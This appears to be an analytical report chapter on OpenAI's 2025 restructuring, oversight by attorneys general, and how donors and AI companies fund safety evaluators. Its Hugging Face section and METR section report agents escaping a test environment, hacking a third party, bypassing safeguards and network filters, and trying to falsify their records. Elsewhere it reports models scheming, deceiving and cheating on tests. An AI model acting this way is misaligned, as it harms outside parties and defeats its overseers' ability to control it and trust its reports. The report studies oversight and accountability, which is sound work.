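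The larger tax benefit may come later, if the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, sells its shares, which cost it almost nothing. An ordinary company that sold $25 billion of such shares would owe about $5.25 billion in federal tax at the 21% corporate rate, while a charity would usually owe little or nothing.

In return, a charity's assets must keep serving its stated purpose, so its directors could not, for example, sell them cheaply to a company they own. Beneficiaries are badly placed to enforce this, especially when they are "all of humanity", as OpenAI's are, so the law gives the job to the attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Attorney General Kathy Jennings as the representative of those beneficiaries. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware but has its headquarters in California, so California's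 attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has authority over it. This authority comes from charity law, not the tax code, and would normally survive the loss of the tax exemption.

### From donors to investors

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges from backers including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services. During its later dispute with Musk, OpenAI said it had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Together, these donations amount to about 13% of the $1 billion pledged.

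Open Philanthropy's donation in March 2017 was the one most plainly meant to influence safety. It gave $30 million over three years, more than a fifth of all the donations, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it made the grant more for this partnership than for the work the money would fund. Karnofsky and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

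The seat's effect is much harder to establish. In 2018 OpenAI published a charter that promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if the rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it delayed the full release of a language model, GPT-2, for fear of misuse. Both steps fit what Open Philanthropy wanted, but other directors and many employees wanted them too, and the board met in private. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year Amodei and his sister founded Anthropic, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it the same year.

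By then donors mattered much less. Developing the models cost more than OpenAI could raise in gifts, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, an essay by a scholar of non-profits, describes the deal with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. Microsoft's profits were capped at 100 times its initial investment. It got no seat on the charity's board, but $13 billion was almost a hundred times what donors had given in total, and OpenAI could not have replaced it quickly.

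### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody seriously disputed its legal right to dismiss him. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The crisis also put at risk a planned deal, valuing the company at about $86 billion, in which many of them hoped to sell shares. Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board, including Toner.

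A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were worried about product safety, so the episode is only limited evidence about who controls safety. But a board that ordered a halt to a dangerous model would face much the same difficulty, because employees with valuable shares and the supplier of the company's computers might refuse to go along with it. Open Philanthropy was in a weaker position than the board, because OpenAI had long since spent the grant and the funder had nothing left to withhold.

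### How OpenAI's first plan failed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its charity from its business. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, the charity would have run philanthropic projects with no explicit connection to AI safety. Investors wanted the change. The Conversation reports that $6.6 billion raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. Half of a later $40 billion investment by the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank also depended on restructuring. OpenAI therefore needed prompt assurance that the attorneys general would not object.

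In April 2025 ten former employees, backed by three Nobel laureates, asked Jennings and Bonta to block the plan, ABC News reported in *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. A group of labour leaders and non-profits had already sent a petition. OpenAI's reply to the petition, a letter to Bonta titled *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), complained of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. But earlier in the month it sent that letter, OpenAI had dropped the idea of removing the charity from control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

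The attorneys general had an interest in claiming the credit, and OpenAI was under pressure in the same direction from campaigners, Musk's lawsuit and bad publicity. Even so, the evidence of influence is better here than for most of the public funders in earlier sections. OpenAI had published a plan, officials who could challenge it in court had asked for something else, and OpenAI then signed terms that contradicted the plan. The officials had paid nothing for this influence, which came from charity law and the investors' deadlines.

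### What OpenAI agreed to

Delaware published its terms on 28 October 2025, when Jennings announced that she would not object. California set out its terms in a signed agreement dated the day before, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The foundation received about 26% of it, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. That stake was worth $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), and employees and other investors hold the rest.

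The foundation controls the company through special shares, called Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. These shares give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create other shares that can elect directors. The foundation could therefore sell ordinary shares to pay for its grants without losing control. Its board may also give up the Class N shares. It must tell Bonta at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, which gives him time to go to court but no explicit veto.

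Directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh shareholders' interests against the public's, but OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is for AGI to benefit humanity, when they decide safety and security questions. If repairing a broken safeguard would delay a model by six weeks and lose $2 billion in sales, the directors could not count the lost sales as a reason to release the model without the repair. They could still argue that releasing it sooner would serve the mission by helping sick people.

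The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board, has the most direct control over safety. It oversees how OpenAI and its affiliates develop and release models. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions, and send Bonta a copy.

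Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who also advises the British fund that OpenAI supports, already chaired the committee and kept the post under the new structure. He may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives what its directors receive. Within a year, the foundation needed only one other director who did not also serve on the company's board. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) reported that OpenAI had to add two independent members to the committee, but the published terms require only two directors outside the company's board, including Kolter. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission from the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

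OpenAI also announced that the foundation would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI, which includes safety work. That is more than 100 times what Canada and Germany promised LawZero, and about 19% of what the foundation's stake was then worth. The California memorandum does not mention the $25 billion, so Bonta would struggle to enforce that commitment under the agreement. The foundation can decide how much of the money goes to safety. Its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so if research led regulators to slow OpenAI down, the foundation could have less to give away.

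### From a breach to a court order

Suppose Kolter's committee tells OpenAI to stop training an AI agent until engineers have fixed a flaw in the system that keeps the agent off the internet. Suppose managers then resume training when the flaw is only partly fixed.

If training resumed, Kolter might find out from the papers for a company board meeting, if the managers mentioned it there. Bonta's office would have to wait for somebody to tell it. Under the memorandum, senior company staff meet the office every quarter, and members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee meet it twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information" about its operations, but the memorandum sets no deadline for reporting a safety incident. Jennings told Delaware Public Media that she expected the committee's safety expert to report problems immediately, but neither state's published terms require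 this. If training resumed the day after a quarterly meeting, the attorneys general might not hear of it for three months unless an employee or a victim came forward.

Once the committee knew of the breach, it could repeat its order. The foundation could enforce the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or dismiss the company's directors. If the foundation did nothing, Bonta could demand documents and then sue. OpenAI has agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court will settle disputes under the memorandum. Jennings could bring her own case in Delaware. An ordinary ChatGPT user generally could not enforce the charity's purpose, however much the breach affected her.

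The memorandum sets no fines and does not list what a judge may order. A judge could probably require OpenAI to obey the committee, and could punish it for contempt if it refused. Charity law also lets courts remove directors who break their duties, or make them repay misused assets. A judge could in theory undo the whole restructuring, because Bonta's agreement not to object relied on OpenAI having told him the truth. But SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment two months after the deal, and a judge would hesitate to undo it after so many outsiders had invested.

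There might be no breach if the committee had examined the hole and approved the training. The terms settle who decides and what they may consider, but not how safe a model has to be. A court could ask whether the directors had been loyal and careful, but it would not normally reassess the risk itself.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's lawsuit in November, describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it realised it had lost control of the agents only days later, after hearing from Hugging Face.

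The incident exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 terms. Kolter is entitled to the same information as the company's directors, but that doesn't help when nobody in the company has noticed a problem. And the committee's most explicit power is to halt a release, but these models did their damage before release. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could have demanded a better test environment beforehand, though whether it did is not public.

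That summer and autumn, OpenAI made several decisions of the kind the committee can order. In August it paused some of its training for two weeks. In September it stopped training its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks during tests, according to Reuters. The public evidence does not establish whether Kolter's committee ordered these measures, advised on them or only heard about them.

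There is also no documented order from either attorney general behind any of them. The August pause came before Bonta opened his formal investigation, although he said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The September measures came after the investigation opened, but also just after another agent had got around its restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* connects the training pause to an agent that bypassed several safeguards, which would explain the decision without any pressure from either attorney general.

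### What the attorneys general did in 2026

Bonta served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, around the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says he wanted answers about cybersecurity incidents beyond the Hugging Face attack. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings had also served a subpoena. Two weeks later Bonta sued the foundation and the company.

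Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details and of answering his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that every major AI laboratory faces this problem and that the suit singles out one of them. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had published detailed reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

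If Bonta's description of the subpoenas is fair, the quarterly meetings and "timely information" promised in 2025 did not give him what he needed, and he had to resort to subpoenas, which he could issue to any company.

The same is true of the lawsuit. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance through its testing, meaning that the testing harms or endangers many people. A prosecutor could make both claims against a developer that had never been a charity. Florida has no part in the 2025 agreements, yet its attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless outsiders oversaw it. Pennsylvania joined a group of states demanding answers about the breach. Ordinary state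 law was evidently enough to bring OpenAI to court, and the charity terms may have contributed little beyond familiarity with the company.

Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a judge counted only 80 losses of control, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for a company valued at $852 billion. If the judge counted each of a million misled users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Any penalty against the foundation would come out of money it holds for the public.

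A court order to change OpenAI's practices could matter far more than the money. A judge might, for example, forbid OpenAI from testing its strongest hacking agents on any machine that can reach the internet. No funder in the earlier sections has imposed such a specific safety requirement. The order might take years to obtain, though, and OpenAI would appeal.

### Could a donor enforce the purpose?

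Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had turned a charity he had helped finance into a business for their own benefit. He asked for as much as $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He said he had understood what was happening only in 2023. OpenAI, which had created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, five years before he sued, answered that he had been close enough to know much earlier. Musk said he would appeal. A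 separate question about competition law was still open when SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported the verdict.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, or how far a donor can hold a charity to its purpose. Under American law, a person who makes an outright gift usually keeps no right to enforce its purpose and must leave that to the attorney general. Musk got little help from California's attorney general, Bonta. Musk had brought him into the case, but in early 2025 Bonta asked to be dismissed, arguing in part that the US Constitution limits suits against states in federal court (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)).

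Even a donor who sued in time might have found it hard to reverse the restructuring, because two state attorneys general had approved it. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials. A private donor would have to persuade the court that those officials were wrong. Musk's suit was an awkward test of whether a donor could do this, because he also owned a competitor.

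Musk and Open Philanthropy both had seats on OpenAI's board, but neither could control what happened after they left. A donor who wants more lasting influence would need to write it into the gift, for instance by paying in yearly instalments and reserving the right to reclaim the money if the charity changes course. OpenAI might have turned down such a gift in 2015, but refusing would have been harder then than in 2019, when Microsoft was offering a billion dollars.

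### How strong is the public's hold?

These terms arguably give the public more power over safety decisions than it has at any other AI developer. OpenAI signed them, neither side can cancel California's memorandum alone, and a judge can enforce it. Unlike LawZero's funding, the terms do not depend on a yearly budget vote. A committee with duties to the public can stop OpenAI from releasing a model with a dangerous flaw, whereas a company told of such a flaw by US CAISI may release the model anyway. Jennings also said from the start that she was "not shy" about suing.

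Critics reply that OpenAI's own directors hold most of this power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes one critic, Weissman, who called the foundation's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board did try to impose its will in November 2023, but the outcome supports his view. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports similar worries among experts and advocates, who saw many ways for the company to end up in charge.

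The Conversation's essay notes that OpenAI left the word "safely" out of its mission statement in a tax filing released in November 2025. The omission is a bad sign about its priorities, but it probably has little legal effect. The memorandum refers to the mission in the foundation's certificate of incorporation, not the one on its tax form, and the separate clause on safety applies either way.

California's interests are a more serious problem. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's jobs, offices and tax payments in the state, and OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters there. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped to turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California therefore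 depends partly on the success of a company it supervises. Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that his office is still independent, though a later attorney general facing a deficit might be more lenient.

The critics have the better argument so far, though they give too little weight to the committee's right to halt a release, which is a substantial power on paper. The committee has not publicly blocked a model that managers wanted to release, and Bonta brought his case under laws that apply to every business. A dated record of the committee overruling the company even once would be considerable evidence against the critics, and OpenAI could publish one without revealing how the model works.

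## Evaluators and safety charities paid by donors and AI companies

Some charities have tested OpenAI's models with private donors' money. One is METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. METR lists AISI among its many donors and has a small contract with the European AI Office, but most of its named supporters are foundations and wealthy individuals. Charities like METR would have little reason to want more government money if private money came with fewer conditions or lasted longer.

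### One donor behind most of the money

Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a small online grantmaking platform. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, came next with $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave $35 million and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic $30 million. Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the roughly $566 million from all the funders in Manifund's table. Its total includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and without that its share would be 67%. The table leaves out governments, AI companies' own safety teams and some smaller foundations.

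Manifund estimates that the same funders will give about $1.85 billion in 2026, and that Coefficient Giving's share will fall to 54%. Much of the change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. These forecasts are rough. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, and by 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the safety grants it was finalising in June.

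The funders are also less separate than they appear in the table. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a donor to SFF and funded $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main round. He is also backing Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. A charity that Coefficient Giving rejects could apply to both SFF and Lightcone Commons, where different people would judge its application, but Moskovitz funds those too.

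Even a charity with several funders may therefore depend on a few people. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its main supporters. Small donors give too little to replace such funders. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, 2,171 donors gave Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund $1.5 million in 2025, or about $690 each. Coefficient Giving gave $1.5 million every 32 hours on average, and Longview is now closing the fund. Coefficient Giving itself wants more donors to enter the field, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of its position in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*.

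Private donors can also withdraw money for reasons that an American agency would struggle to defend in court, because the First Amendment does not restrict Tallinn or Moskovitz as it does a federal agency. On 3 October 2026, three days after announcing its grants, SFF withdrew its recommendation for one researcher. Manifund reports that SFF called his public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF".

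### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund showed how quickly a large private donor can disappear. It opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes.

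On 10 November 2022 the fund's staff resigned, warning that it probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers.

Some grantees then faced demands to return money they had already received. American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a company recover certain payments from the two years before it failed, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. For example, a charity might have received $300,000 of a $500,000 grant and spent $250,000 on salaries. It would not receive the remaining $200,000, and it might also face a demand for the $300,000 with only $50,000 of that money left.

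Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to repay $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate also sought records about $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, chose to return its $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, whatever the law required.

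After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, but it also paused most new commitments in the same field while it reassessed its plans. The collapse therefore left grantees more dependent on a single donor, which had itself become more cautious.

Public funders can also stop paying suddenly, as the National Science Foundation did in 2025. But a university can normally keep grant money it has already spent properly and can go to court, while FTX's grantees had, at best, a claim against a bankrupt company.

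### What evaluators accept from AI companies

AI companies are another source of private money, and they have reasons to want outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this testing as a way to check the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. Evaluators disagree about what they should accept from companies in return for testing.

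METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their models free of charge for its tests and research. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained that it was open to donations from individual staff at AI laboratories, provided that the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation "made by or at the direction of" an employee of a leading AI company, according to its *Why donate?* page. It must therefore raise money elsewhere, and Barnes acknowledged that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree, especially as salaries at AI companies soared.

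Like AISI, METR still depends on the companies for access to their models, and Barnes named free access as one of METR's conflicting incentives. Access also requires METR to keep some information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes rules that cover its funding and its relationships with laboratories as well as technical secrets, so outsiders may not learn of every arrangement.

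Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, is funded by donations and commercial work. Although Anthropic may have paid for the testing, Apollo advised it in 2025 not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice and said it had largely fixed the problem in the version it released.

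Apollo later worked with OpenAI on a training method, published in September 2025, that reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. This raises a different concern, because an evaluator that helps develop a method has some interest in finding that it works. Somebody else should probably test the next model that uses it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was criticised for being slow to disclose that OpenAI had commissioned its FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch announced the benchmark, a set of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve, in November 2024. It did not disclose OpenAI's role until 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%.

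Epoch later said its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying or that OpenAI could see most of the questions and solutions. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on them. In this case the written condition caused the harm, because it kept readers from learning a fact they needed to judge the score.

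There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. The released version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, lower than OpenAI had reported. But OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, on a different selection of the problems, so the gap does not prove cheating.

Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with its contributors. It later disclosed who owned the FrontierMath problems and who had access to them, and arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 of them from OpenAI. If a model solved 40% of the other problems but only 15% of these, Epoch would have reason to suspect that the model had been exposed to the solutions to the others. Epoch AI's *Support us* says that Epoch does not lobby or take positions on AI policy. This protects it from one kind of bias, but would not have prevented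 what went wrong with FrontierMath.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is a much better documented case of how a company can influence an evaluator without paying it. On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident, and METR published a 91-page one with Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at the usual price. The three investigators needed the models to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

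OpenAI controlled the investigators' access. It planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, to fill gaps they had found in the data. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. On the third they received a much fuller set. To check whether it was complete, METR took 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript in which each was written. It estimated that the agents in its files had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

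The investigators could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing the model too. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining agents, to analyse the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

OpenAI also set the dates and agreed a list of seven questions with METR. One, which OpenAI requested, was whether the hacking test that the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The question was reasonable, since perhaps 30% to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to break into as instructed, which encouraged the agents to cheat. It also suited OpenAI, because some of the blame then fell on a test that others had designed. The agreement excluded the subjects that regulators would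 probably care about most: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. METR kept the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had not. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

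The investigators made an unusual admission in a footnote. They knew that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their conclusions.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much this mattered. One argued that *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* could not be called independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could end METR's access and free computing if it disliked the result. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

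The first commenter overstated OpenAI's control over the findings. A company with full control would hardly have approved a report that about 700 of its agents had joined an attack and that some had tried to falsify their own records. METR's account of those days seems credible, especially given its check on the transcripts. But OpenAI limited the questions, so its own decisions went almost entirely unexamined. METR could not easily have refused those limits, because it had no legal right of entry and no other way to see the transcripts. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* could still cite METR's work as a third-party assessment.

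### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and could follow a model through training instead of seeing it shortly before release or after an accident.

A METR researcher spent three weeks working on Anthropic's internal monitoring systems for one of several company reviews that METR has published. In 2026 METR also tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave each company a private report, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR had long wanted firmer arrangements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR described its early work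 with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it had no formal commitments on access.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies would solve some of the problems in the Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator at OpenAI who noticed that an agent had got around a network filter would not have to wait for an invitation, and the company could not restrict her to a week of its choosing. But if she needed a manager's permission to open the logs or to tell anyone outside, she might be able to disclose less than METR could, even if she knew more.

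An AI company could pay its evaluator directly, as companies pay their financial auditors, but then it could also replace an evaluator it found too strict. Donors could pay instead. Manifund describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), including at least $5 million from Jaan Tallinn, for inspections between AI laboratories under independent supervision. A government could also charge every large developer a fee and choose the evaluators itself, so that no company paid its own evaluator.

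An independent income would not rule out capture of an evaluator, but a fixed-term appointment and a waiting period before she could join the company would help. She would also need the right to publish, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and security, and the right to tell the public when the company had removed something important. METR had the right to disclose such removals in August, and without it readers could not have judged the effect of OpenAI's redactions. The September pledges were voluntary, so each company can decide how much its evaluators may see and disclose unless a law or contract sets these conditions.

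### Does the sponsor shape the finding?

Medicine has much better evidence on sponsorship than AI does. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane systematic review updated by Andreas Lundh and colleagues in 2017, combined 75 papers that had compared drug and medical device studies funded by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

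A correlation like this does not show that a company interfered. Suppose a drug company and a public agency each fund 50 trials. The company picks drugs that did well in early tests, and 38 of its trials succeed. The agency takes on riskier drugs that nobody else will test, and 30 succeed. The company's trials are 27% more likely to succeed, even though it never spoke to the researchers after paying them. A sponsor can also raise its success rate without falsifying any results, by choosing a weak rival product for the comparison or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

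Lundh and colleagues did not find that company-funded trials were generally worse on standard measures of quality, and blinding, which stops patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment, was somewhat better in those trials. But the conclusions of company-funded studies matched their results less often than in other studies. Companies' choice of promising drugs to test cannot easily explain that difference, which suggests that sponsorship sometimes affects how researchers describe their findings.

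Studies of AI research have mostly measured what companies fund and publish, not whether their money changes the findings. In a 2025 study of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, Max Gnewuch and colleagues found that the share with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of the industry-funded ones were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding. Companies may have paid for better work, or chosen researchers and subjects that were already attracting attention.

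*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while their attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. The study compared papers by where the researchers worked, so it shows little about how a corporate grant affects a university laboratory. The shift fits selection better than interference, because a company preparing a model for launch will naturally study what could delay it.

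Stronger evidence would come from comparing versions of the same work. In METR's case, an independent reader could compare the private report with the public one and see which findings, if any, OpenAI's comments had softened. For benchmarks, two groups, one funded by the developer and one not, could test the same model and publish their methods before either saw the scores.

### Donors who own AI shares

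Much of the money for safety research may soon come from people who grew rich by building AI. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees also intend to give. The company listed its shares in November 2026, which will make such gifts easier. The pledges could be worth tens of billions of dollars or more, but the founders' promises are not legally binding. The OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% would be worth roughly $220 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Manifund expects the foundation to spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026, about 0.1% of the stake's value.

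The older safety donors also have some connection to this wealth. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, also invested. Investors can sell or give away their shares, so these investments do not show what each of them owns today. Coefficient Giving, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences together accounted for about 85% of the 2025 giving in Manifund's table.

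A donor with $5 billion in one AI company's shares might give 2% of their value each year, or $100 million. If one of the company's models caused a disaster and the shares fell by 40%, the same rate would provide only $60 million, just when evaluators had the most to investigate. The FTX Future Fund's grantees faced a similar risk, because their income also depended on one company's fortunes.

The argument for such donors is that they often understand the field better than a ministry or an ordinary foundation. Someone who has trained a large model may recognise a useless safety test sooner than a panel of generalists would, and can act quickly. Donors who own shares in an AI company also do not always protect its interests. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could make Anthropic less profitable. His record is better evidence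 of his motives than a general suspicion is, but it is not evidence of how thousands of newly rich employees will behave.

Donors with inside knowledge of an AI company may also share the views common inside it. An Anthropic employee may sincerely believe that the company's approach to safety is the best one and fund people who agree. Her giving could leave the company's critics short of money even if she never tried to suppress criticism.

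Some funders have tried to separate their decisions from their investments. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures now, by default, donate the equity they receive from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they do not profit from policies their grants help to promote. Astralis, a European foundation that supports METR, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments active in AI policy. It still expected to direct about $100 million in 2026. That would be enough to fund many evaluators, but it is only about 5% of what Manifund expects the whole group to give. Most safety charities could not follow Astralis's rule without finding new donors.
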